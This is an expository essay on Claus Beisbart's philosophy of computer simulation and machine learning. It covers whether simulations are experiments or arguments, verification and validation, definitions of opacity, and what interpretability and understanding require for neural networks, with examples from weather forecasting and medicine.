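Scientists often speak of "computer experiments", in which they vary the initial conditions, wait for the outcome and are sometimes surprised by it. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that a simulation study is an experiment performed on a programmed computer. In the same year Margaret Morrison argued that the outputs of some simulations should count as measurements of the target system. Physicists also need models to turn a pointer's position into a value for an electric current, so the use of models does not by itself separate simulation from measurement. Morrison also saw an indirect causal link between the target system and the output.

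Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, replies that people experiment on a thing only if they intervene on it, observe it, and do both to learn how it reacts. In a simulation, that thing would have to be the computer or the target system. But a scientist who reads "1.2" on a printout learns, say, the surface temperature of a simulated star, and usually has no idea what state of the processor led to that figure. If she sends her program to a large network, she may not even know which machine ran it. Beisbart agrees with Parker that hardware failures matter to the reliability of simulations, but compares the computer to an instrument, which can fail without being the object of an experiment.

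The target system is an even less likely candidate. Cosmologists do not change or observe the early universe by simulating it, and Morrison herself conceded that simulations do not manipulate their targets. A simulation that starts from measured data adds no new observation. Its results do contain information about the world, which makes Morrison's view tempting, but that information comes from the earlier measurements.

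Beisbart adds an argument from what he calls over-control. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested whether the Earth moves through the ether, a medium many physicists then believed in. Their set-up did not determine the answer in advance. To simulate the experiment, a programmer would have to assume, at least implicitly, that the Earth does or does not move relative to the ether, and the result would follow from that assumption. A simulation alone therefore cannot refute its own assumptions, whereas an experiment can.

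Someone might object that the outcome of a real experiment can also follow from known laws, for instance when physicists study a fluid whose equations they know but cannot solve. Beisbart answers that they could perform the same experiment without knowing the equations, but could not run the simulation without them. He admits that the distinction between assumptions a method needs and those people merely happen to hold may be too unstable to support this argument. His case against Morrison would still stand, because it requires only that nobody observes the target system.

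Beisbart also imagines a mathematical genius who carries out all the steps of a program in a few milliseconds, with the same errors as a computer. Scientists could use her results for the same purposes, although she has performed no experiment. He proposes instead that simulations can model possible experiments. Setting the initial conditions stands in for an intervention, and inspecting the output stands in for an observation. This explains why simulating feels like experimenting, even when no human could perform the imagined intervention, such as rearranging the matter in the early universe.

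Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, look like a harder case for the argument view, because nobody can infer the outcome of a random process such as a coin toss. Beisbart and Norton illustrate the method by estimating π/4, the average value of √(1 − x²) for x between 0 and 1. A computer draws random numbers from this range, applies the formula to each and averages the results. One series of calculations gave 0.816 with 100 numbers, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000, while the true value is about 0.7854. The argument for the last estimate has three premises: the numbers are evenly spread, the average of the formula's results for them is 0.785, and the average for a large, evenly spread set is very probably close to the true value. The conclusion is that π/4 is very probably about 0.785.

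Beisbart and Norton hold that a method can give knowledge of the world only through discovery, which requires contact with the world, or through inference from what people already know. A Monte Carlo simulation may use a roulette wheel or a Geiger counter, but scientists learn nothing new about these devices from it, and a suitable computer program would give practically the same result. The randomness therefore adds no discovery, which leaves inference. This argument depends on there being only two possibilities, but the example of π/4 shows directly how the inference works.

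Florian Boge (2019), in *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments. He denies that people use them as they use arguments or gain knowledge from them in the same way, and calls them "surrogate experiments". In practice, this is close to Beisbart's view of simulations as modelled experiments, though Boge rejects the argument view. According to the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), philosophers alternated for about a quarter of a century between treating simulations as models and as experiments, and some now treat them as scientific instruments or as a method in their own right.

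### What the inference leaves out

Beisbart (2017) later qualified the argument view in *Advancing knowledge through computer simulations?*, where he concluded that the inference from inputs to outputs is not sufficient for knowledge. Scientists also need reasons to believe that the computer has carried out the right sort of inference. Suppose a student downloads an untested program that happens to work perfectly and uses it to predict an eclipse. The premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, but the student has no good reason to trust the result.

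Such reasons come from verification, which means checking that a simulation solves its equations correctly. Validation means checking that its results fit the target system. For the falling ball, comparing the calculated distance with ½gt² is verification, and comparing it with the fall of a real ball is validation. If the ball were replaced with a feather, a program could pass the first test and still fail the second, because the equation ignores air resistance. In 2019 Beisbart and the sociologist Nicole Saam edited a large handbook, *Computer Simulation Validation*, which covers the basic concepts, practical methods and philosophical questions, with applications in fields such as particle physics.

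Scientists mostly use simulations when nobody knows the exact solution, so programmers test their code on special cases with known solutions. They can also create such cases by choosing a solution and working out which equation it solves. They then check that the program finds that solution. These tests make errors less likely but do not rule them out in the cases that scientists care about.

In practice the two tasks are hard to separate. The Euler method made the simulated ball fall too slowly, and air resistance also slows a fall. If a light object really fell only 0.1 metres in 0.2 seconds, the simulation would match the measurement, but only because a numerical error made up for a missing force. Scientists who validate a simulation therefore often also have to show that it solves its equations correctly. Even then, several models may fit the same data, so geoscientists face a form of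 the underdetermination that troubles cosmologists. Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 1994 that, partly for this reason, models of natural systems cannot be completely validated.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters for the argument view. Grünke (2022), in *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science*, a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines the view in a chapter written with Julie Schweer. They agree that a computer derives its outputs by deduction, but point out that scientists often compare many runs and infer a general pattern from them. This step is inductive, so the conclusion could be false even if all the outputs are correct. Grünke and Schweer think the argument view describes very well how a simulation works but cannot fully explain how people gain new knowledge with it.

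In 2012, Beisbart limited the view to a single run of a program and left validation aside, adding that one could probably reconstruct validation as an argument too. So Grünke and Schweer's criticism does not refute the reconstruction thesis, but it does count against the view as an answer to Beisbart's original question about knowledge of the world. If a weather forecast deserves our trust, that is mostly because of the evidence for the model and the program, and we can learn little from the argument view about how good that evidence must be.

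### Opacity

A scientist may have good reason to trust a simulation but be unable to say why it produced a particular result. Paul Humphreys, one of the first philosophers to write about simulations, called them opaque. In 2009, he defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys's definition of opacity does not make clear what the relevant elements are or what one has to know about them. If an element is a large part of the calculation, such as the state of the whole system at a certain time, there may be few enough elements for a scientist to know their results, and the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Either way, the definition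 does not clearly make simulations opaque in the sense Humphreys had in mind.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a more precise definition of opacity in 2018. They treat a simulation as a justification, much as Beisbart does in the argument view, and call it opaque to a person who cannot survey all its steps. The idea goes back to the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. For their proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had a computer check more than 1,000 configurations, too many for a human to check in a reasonable time. On Beisbart's reading of Durán and Formanek, a simulation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. This avoids the dilemma because the whole calculation remains too long to check however one divides it up.

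Beisbart finds this definition too narrow. Programmers know that nobody can verify a large simulation by hand, and they have developed their tests for this reason. More importantly, a person could check everything and still not understand the result. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the calculations and has confirmed that each is correct. She may know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1, without grasping that it exceeded 1 because of these earlier values. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of these values had been different.

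Durán and Formanek could reply that they wanted a technical term for a problem about justification, and that Susan's difficulty is a different problem. Beisbart answers that a technical definition should stay close to the ordinary meaning of "opaque", because authors otherwise slip back into the ordinary meaning. For example, Cyrille Imbert considers simulations opaque partly because they often need experts from several fields, none of whom understands the whole. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it has little to do with the number of steps. Even so, Susan's case mainly shows that there are two problems, whichever one is called opacity.

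Beisbart defines a particular use of a method as opaque to the degree that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. He means scientists who have set up the method and applied it for the first time, so they already know the model and how the program implements it. A method as a whole is opaque to the degree that its typical uses are. The definition covers any method with outcomes, including laboratory experiments and machine learning.

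Beisbart applies it to HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office that links a simulated atmosphere and a simulated ocean once per simulated day. In one study, the model projected that the global sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Explaining this figure through the electrical processes in the computer, or through the individual calculations, is far too complicated for anyone to know the explanation. The third option is to explain it through the model's initial conditions, its equations, and the fact that the program solves the equations to a sufficient approximation. Scientists can know all of this, the last part through verification, so it is not especially hard to know why the model produced the figure.

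Understanding why the model gives a particular result is much harder. Beisbart draws on Alison Hills, who holds that people who understand why something is so can also reason about similar cases. A climate scientist would have to infer how the sea level in the model would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, and what changes would lead to a rise of 0.32 metres instead of 0.44. Nobody can do this reliably just by thinking about the equations, so the simulation is opaque.

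She could change the program and run it again, but Beisbart points out that this takes a lot of computing time. On one type of processor, a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours for each simulated month. At that rate, the 110 years up to 2100 would take 220 days. Johannes Lenhard has suggested that scientists can get a feel for a model by trying many variations. Beisbart agrees that this helps, but it requires even more runs, and scientists usually learn only the direction of a change, for instance that rainfall increases, not its size.

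The appeal to computing time is the weaker part of this reply, since faster machines would make the same simulation less opaque. A study that Beisbart cites suggests a better reply. In 2007, Matthew Collins and colleagues varied the ocean component of a climate model and found only small changes in the global temperature. They wrote that the next step was to understand why, so they knew what happened under the altered conditions but did not yet think they understood it. This supports Beisbart's claim that understanding is difficult, but it also suggests that understanding requires more than being able to work out, at least with a computer's help, what would happen in similar cases.

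There is also a tension between opacity and the argument view. In 2012 Beisbart treated the scientist and the computer as a single reasoning system. If that system must also understand the result, it can work out many of the altered cases by rerunning the program, and the simulation is less opaque than it seems. If only the human must understand it, opacity is easy to explain, but it is less clear why the computer should count as part of the reasoner when the question is about knowledge. In 2021 Beisbart notes that such coupled systems may now be the relevant agents, and he leaves open what opacity would mean for them.

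## Machine learning: interpretability, opacity and understanding

Beisbart turned to machine learning around 2019. According to the University of Bern, he published "Ethik in die Maschinen!" (roughly "Put ethics into the machines!") in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 15 October 2019. On 22 November he gave a talk on opacity to a research project about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The talk had the same title as the 2021 article on simulations.

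A larger project followed from December 2020 to November 2024. Its working hypothesis, according to the University of Bern's *Improving Interpretability. Philosophy of Science Perspectives on Machine Learning*, was that philosophical work on explanation and understanding can help make sense of interpretability. The team conceded that philosophers cannot discover how the models work, but thought they could clarify what people want when they ask for interpretable ones. The University of Bern lists the Swiss National Science Foundation as the funder.

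Programmers write the rules that a traditional program follows, but in machine learning they specify only how the program learns from data. A deep neural network is a machine learning model made of many layers of simple connected units. Training on data determines the strengths of the connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. With this function, a unit that receives 3 and 2 through connections with strengths 0.5 and −1 gets a sum of −0.5 and passes on 0.

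The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each point in an X-ray image, and the last layer produces a prediction, such as "healthy" or "ill". During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the predictions with the correct answers and slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. Anyone with access to the network can look up the strengths afterwards, but they can't see what the network has learned just by reading millions of numbers.

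### What interpretability is

Interpretability is, roughly, the extent to which humans can understand a machine learning model, its training or its outputs. In *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), Beisbart and Tim Räz, then also a philosopher in Bern, reviewed the debate about it. They treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as the same thing and define both through understanding. Adrian Erasmus and two colleagues had separated the terms, arguing that people can already explain a network's outputs, for instance by describing the network as a web of causes, and that interpretation makes such an explanation easier to understand. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction artificial because computer scientists who work on interpretability usually have no such explanation to clarify.

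People also want to understand different things. A patient may ask why a network classified her scan as cancerous, while an engineer asks how it processes scans in general. Beisbart and Räz therefore suggest that interpretability concerns objectual understanding, which means understanding a whole subject and includes answers to several kinds of question. Which question matters depends on who is asking, but whether someone has answered it properly is a matter of fact. Räz later proposed a finer division in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), based on which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it.

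Computer scientists often explain a neural network by approximating it with a simpler model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, since an accurate one would duplicate the network. Explanations of networks would then be either too complicated to use or false. Beisbart and Räz suggest that an explanation has to be true, but that people can gain some understanding from a simplified model if they know where it goes wrong. This works well in physics, where scientists know under what conditions a real gas departs from an ideal one. It is harder to apply to networks, because users often don't know for which inputs the simpler model fails.

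The philosopher Maya Krishnan would rather drop the notion of interpretability and directly pursue the goals it is supposed to serve, such as finding out whether a system discriminates. Beisbart and Räz answer that interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes at once. That is a reason to want it, but it doesn't show that interpretability is the best means to any particular goal.

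### Do scientists need to understand the network itself?

Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can use a network to understand phenomena even if they do not understand the network well. In her view, what limits their understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She gives the example of a program that calculates a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Scientists who use the program don't need to know how it does the multiplication, provided the result is right.

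In another 2022 paper, Räz and Beisbart replied that scientists know the factorial function and are ignorant only of how the program computes it, whereas with a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they don't know the function either. Even for small images of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, about 10²³⁶, and nobody has a short rule that assigns the right digit to each.

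It is also unclear why networks do so well on new data. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in sets of training images, so that there was nothing general to learn. The networks still fitted the training images well, which they could only do by memorizing them. When the labels are correct, networks of the same kind learn something that carries over to new images, and the existing theory of learning didn't explain the difference.

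Räz and Beisbart conclude that a network may predict well for the wrong reasons. For example, a model for hospital admissions predicted well for most patients but made harmful mistakes about others, because it relied on misleading correlations. A scientist who doesn't know which features a network uses can't tell whether those features explain the phenomenon, so she has at best a possible explanation.

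Sullivan could answer that relying on misleading correlations is a fault in the link between model and world, which is what she means by link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart say that how a network combines features is a property of the network itself, and that the two problems can't be neatly separated. This weakens Sullivan's contrast between them, but also makes it harder to say that she has picked the wrong one. Räz and Beisbart grant that networks can improve objectual understanding by revealing correlations, so the dispute is partly about which kind of understanding is at stake. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan gives transparency a larger role, arguing that scientists need more of it when mistakes would have worse consequences.

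### Predicting the weather without explaining it

Beisbart returned to the dispute in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), using a case from weather forecasting. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained networks to predict four quantities, including the temperature two metres above the ground, on a global grid. The inputs were the same quantities at two earlier times and information about the terrain and sunlight. An ensemble of 32 networks produced forecasts only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although the researchers had used almost no knowledge of atmospheric physics. Later networks outperformed conventional models.

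Suppose a scientist trains such a network and it correctly predicts a thunderstorm. Does she understand why the thunderstorm occurs? Beisbart had surveyed theories of understanding with Christoph Baumberger and Georg Brun in "What Is Understanding?" (2017). Many philosophers analyse knowledge as justified true belief, and some have proposed parallel conditions for explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is the case. Beisbart combines these ideas into five conditions, which he keeps broad so that his result doesn't depend on a particular theory:

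- **E:** The scientist has an explanation, an argument that leads to the phenomenon and contains nothing irrelevant. It must also, for example, include a law of nature, describe a cause or mechanism, or follow a pattern that unifies many phenomena.
- **T:** The explanation is correct, at least in its central points.
- **B1:** She accepts it.
- **B2:** She can reason with it, for instance about what would have happened under slightly different conditions.
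- **J:** She has good reasons for accepting it.

To test the first condition, Beisbart extends the argument view from simulations to networks and reconstructs the prediction as an argument. Let f be the function that the network computes. For the weather, the argument runs as follows:

(i) The atmosphere now has the values in the input.

(d) Its later values depend on its present ones as f specifies.

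(r) Therefore, the atmosphere will later have the values in the output.

The argument is valid, and a good record of forecasts supports (d). But (d) is not a known law of nature and doesn't describe a cause or mechanism. It may be possible to break (d) down into statements that do, but nobody can tell without knowing more about the network.

Scientists know more with a conventional simulation because they have built in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids and follow from general physical laws. The same equations also explain the flow of water through a pipe, whereas there is no reason to think that a weather network could predict anything but weather. The earlier example of the falling ball shows the same contrast. The simulation had a premise about how gravity increases the ball's speed. A network trained on many timed falls might predict the distances equally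 well, but its main premise would be only that distance depends on time as f specifies, and gravity would not appear in it.

One might object that many people run simulations without knowing the physics in them. Beisbart answers that somebody needed this knowledge to build the simulation, while people can train a network without it. This is a fair reply, but it shifts the difference from what the user knows to how the tool was made. A meteorologist who runs someone else's simulation without knowing its equations is no better placed to explain the thunderstorm than the user of a network.

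The other conditions also raise problems. A scientist may accept that the network contains a correct explanation without knowing what it is, just as someone can trust that Berta knows where the party is without knowing the address themselves. The scientist then meets B1 and J in a weak sense, but she fails B2 because she can't reason with an explanation she can't state. If she has run the network often, she may be able to guess how a change in the input will affect the output. Beisbart counts this as objectual understanding, because her guesses don't rest on an explanation.

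She could also let the network work out the altered cases. According to Beisbart, the combined system of human and computer would then be what understands, whereas the question was whether the human does. In 2021, he had left the role of such combined systems open. His answer fits the argument view if people may share the gaining of knowledge with a machine but want understanding for themselves. He doesn't explain why the two should differ in this way.

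### Newton's law from a network

Sometimes scientists do find an explanation in a network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained one on the observed orbits of bodies in the solar system. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces given numbers, and found that the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation.

Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The researchers had designed the network so that its connections represented forces between pairs of bodies, and they had assumed Newton's second and third laws of motion. They could recognize certain numbers in the network as forces only because of this knowledge. But the slogan understates the result, because the researchers also recovered from the data the unknown masses and how gravity depends on mass and distance, which the laws of motion don't specify. The example supports the more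 limited conclusion that scientists need some explanatory knowledge to find more of it in a network.

Other philosophers have described cases in which machine learning seems to help without such a special design. Benedikt Knüsel and Baumberger discuss a model trained on data about the Earth's temperature and the factors that change its energy balance. The model reproduced the observed warming only when human influences were included, which suggests that humans caused at least part of it. Helen Meskhidze describes a network that imitates cosmological simulations but runs much faster, so cosmologists can vary its inputs many times to learn which values lead to a universe like the observed one.

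Beisbart accepts these cases but points out that the scientists compared many runs and drew further conclusions from them, whereas his negative result concerns someone who has a single prediction. Their method also requires them to know that no relevant cause is missing from the inputs, because otherwise they could mistake a correlation for a cause. For example, a network might learn that storms follow a falling barometer and then predict a storm whenever someone entered a low reading, even though pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. Even with this knowledge, the scientists have found one causal factor but still lack the laws or mechanism that connect it with the effect.

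This settlement is reasonable, but it answers the original question narrowly. Few scientists who want to understand something would stop after one prediction. Beisbart's more useful result is that high accuracy and low link uncertainty are not enough for understanding, since a network can track a correlation perfectly without revealing its cause.

### Does the result cover general-purpose models?

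Beisbart limits his argument to ordinary networks trained for a specific task. He considers the possibility that a network that predicted successfully across an extremely broad range of cases would plausibly be tracking laws or causes, since superficial correlations could hardly explain so much success. He has no objection in principle to this reasoning, but thinks it does not fit present-day networks, which typically have a narrow range of uses, and he leaves the matter for another occasion.

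That description didn't fit the large language models of 2025, which could write programs, translate texts and answer questions about physics or medicine. They fall outside the result as Beisbart states it, but parts of his argument still apply. A model that handles many subjects need not apply a few principles to all of them, the way physicists apply the Navier–Stokes equations to many kinds of flow, and may instead have learned a vast number of separate regularities. Even if the model contains the right explanation, a user who receives only a prediction does not have that explanation and cannot reason with it.

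However, users can ask a language model to explain the thunderstorm in words. If the answer is correct, and they can check it and reason with it, they may meet all five conditions, much as they would after reading a good textbook. The answer need not describe how the model arrived at its forecast, because the users want to understand the weather, not the model. Beisbart's result therefore holds for bare predictions, but it gives little reason to doubt that people can gain explanatory understanding from general-purpose models.

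### Symptoms and diagnosis

Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) starts from the difficulties that scientists and commentators report when they call machine learning opaque, such as trouble predicting a model's outputs accurately. He compares these difficulties to the symptoms of a disease and asks whether Humphreys's notion of opacity, which is based on not knowing all the relevant elements of a process, is the right diagnosis.

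Beisbart answers that Humphreys's notion applies to some forms of machine learning and accounts for some of the difficulties. The difficulties also arise because researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions of the models. The 2025 paper shows why this matters. Scientists can at least describe a climate simulation as solving the equations for a fluid, but they can describe most networks only in terms of units and connections. Even someone who could follow every step of a network's computation would lack a comparable description in terms of the target system.

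Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026) reports a shift away from fully explaining networks through their components and towards safety work and describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

Beisbart thinks "opacity" can now be used either as an umbrella term for all the difficulties or as a name for one specific problem that does most to explain them. In 2021 he defined a method as opaque if it is hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is closer to the first use because it describes a difficulty and leaves its cause open. In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Sogaard (2024) is more optimistic about finding single causes. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity and traces each to one of five common properties of networks. If he is right, the medical comparison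 may suggest more complexity than there is, at least once the symptoms are properly sorted.

### Medicine and public statements

Beisbart has discussed the practical side of opacity mainly in connection with medicine. He is affiliated with Bern's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and has co-authored studies of whether ChatGPT can write radiology reports, for instance on broken wrists.

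In several talks in 2023 and 2024, Beisbart asked what informed consent requires when doctors use artificial intelligence. Patients normally have to agree to a treatment voluntarily and on the basis of adequate information. In a lecture for a course on deep learning, *Ethical Aspects of Machine Learning (and AI)* (2023), he considered the idea that machines may make decisions for people who have given such consent. He cautioned that the system's opacity can deprive people of the information they need, and that social pressure to use the technology can make their consent less than voluntary.

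How serious the first problem is depends on what patients need to know. They routinely agree to take drugs whose mechanism doctors do not fully understand, because trials have shown the benefits and risks. Similar trials could support consent to an opaque diagnostic system, but they would be less helpful to a patient who wants to know whether the system has overlooked something unusual about her own case.

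In the same lecture, Beisbart linked machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into machines, with reflective equilibrium. A programmer can give a machine general principles, but these may conflict or need interpretation. She can instead train a network on people's judgments about cases, but it may then adopt their biases, and its opacity makes its decisions hard to justify. Beisbart presented hybrid systems, which combine judgments, principles and theories, as another option. He described opacity as a recurring problem in the ethics of machine learning, but thought that people can often solve the ethical issues.

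He took a similar line in the lecture *Bessere Medizin durch Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("Better medicine through artificial intelligence?", 2025). There he discussed Joshua Hatherley's argument that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust involves expecting goodwill. Hatherley concludes that trust will disappear from medicine if machines become more competent than doctors and replace them. Beisbart objected that complete replacement is only one possibility, and that doctors and machines may divide the work so that patients still have someone to trust. This answers the claim that trust must disappear, but whether trust survives in practice will depend on how hospitals use the time and money they save.

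He also warned that systems often work less well for some groups of patients, for example because the training data contain too few of them or include errors. An appearance of objectivity, he added, can hide this. Overall, he thought that artificial intelligence can make medicine better and more effective, depending on how people use it. He called for public education and debate about the technology, and for legal guidelines and standards.
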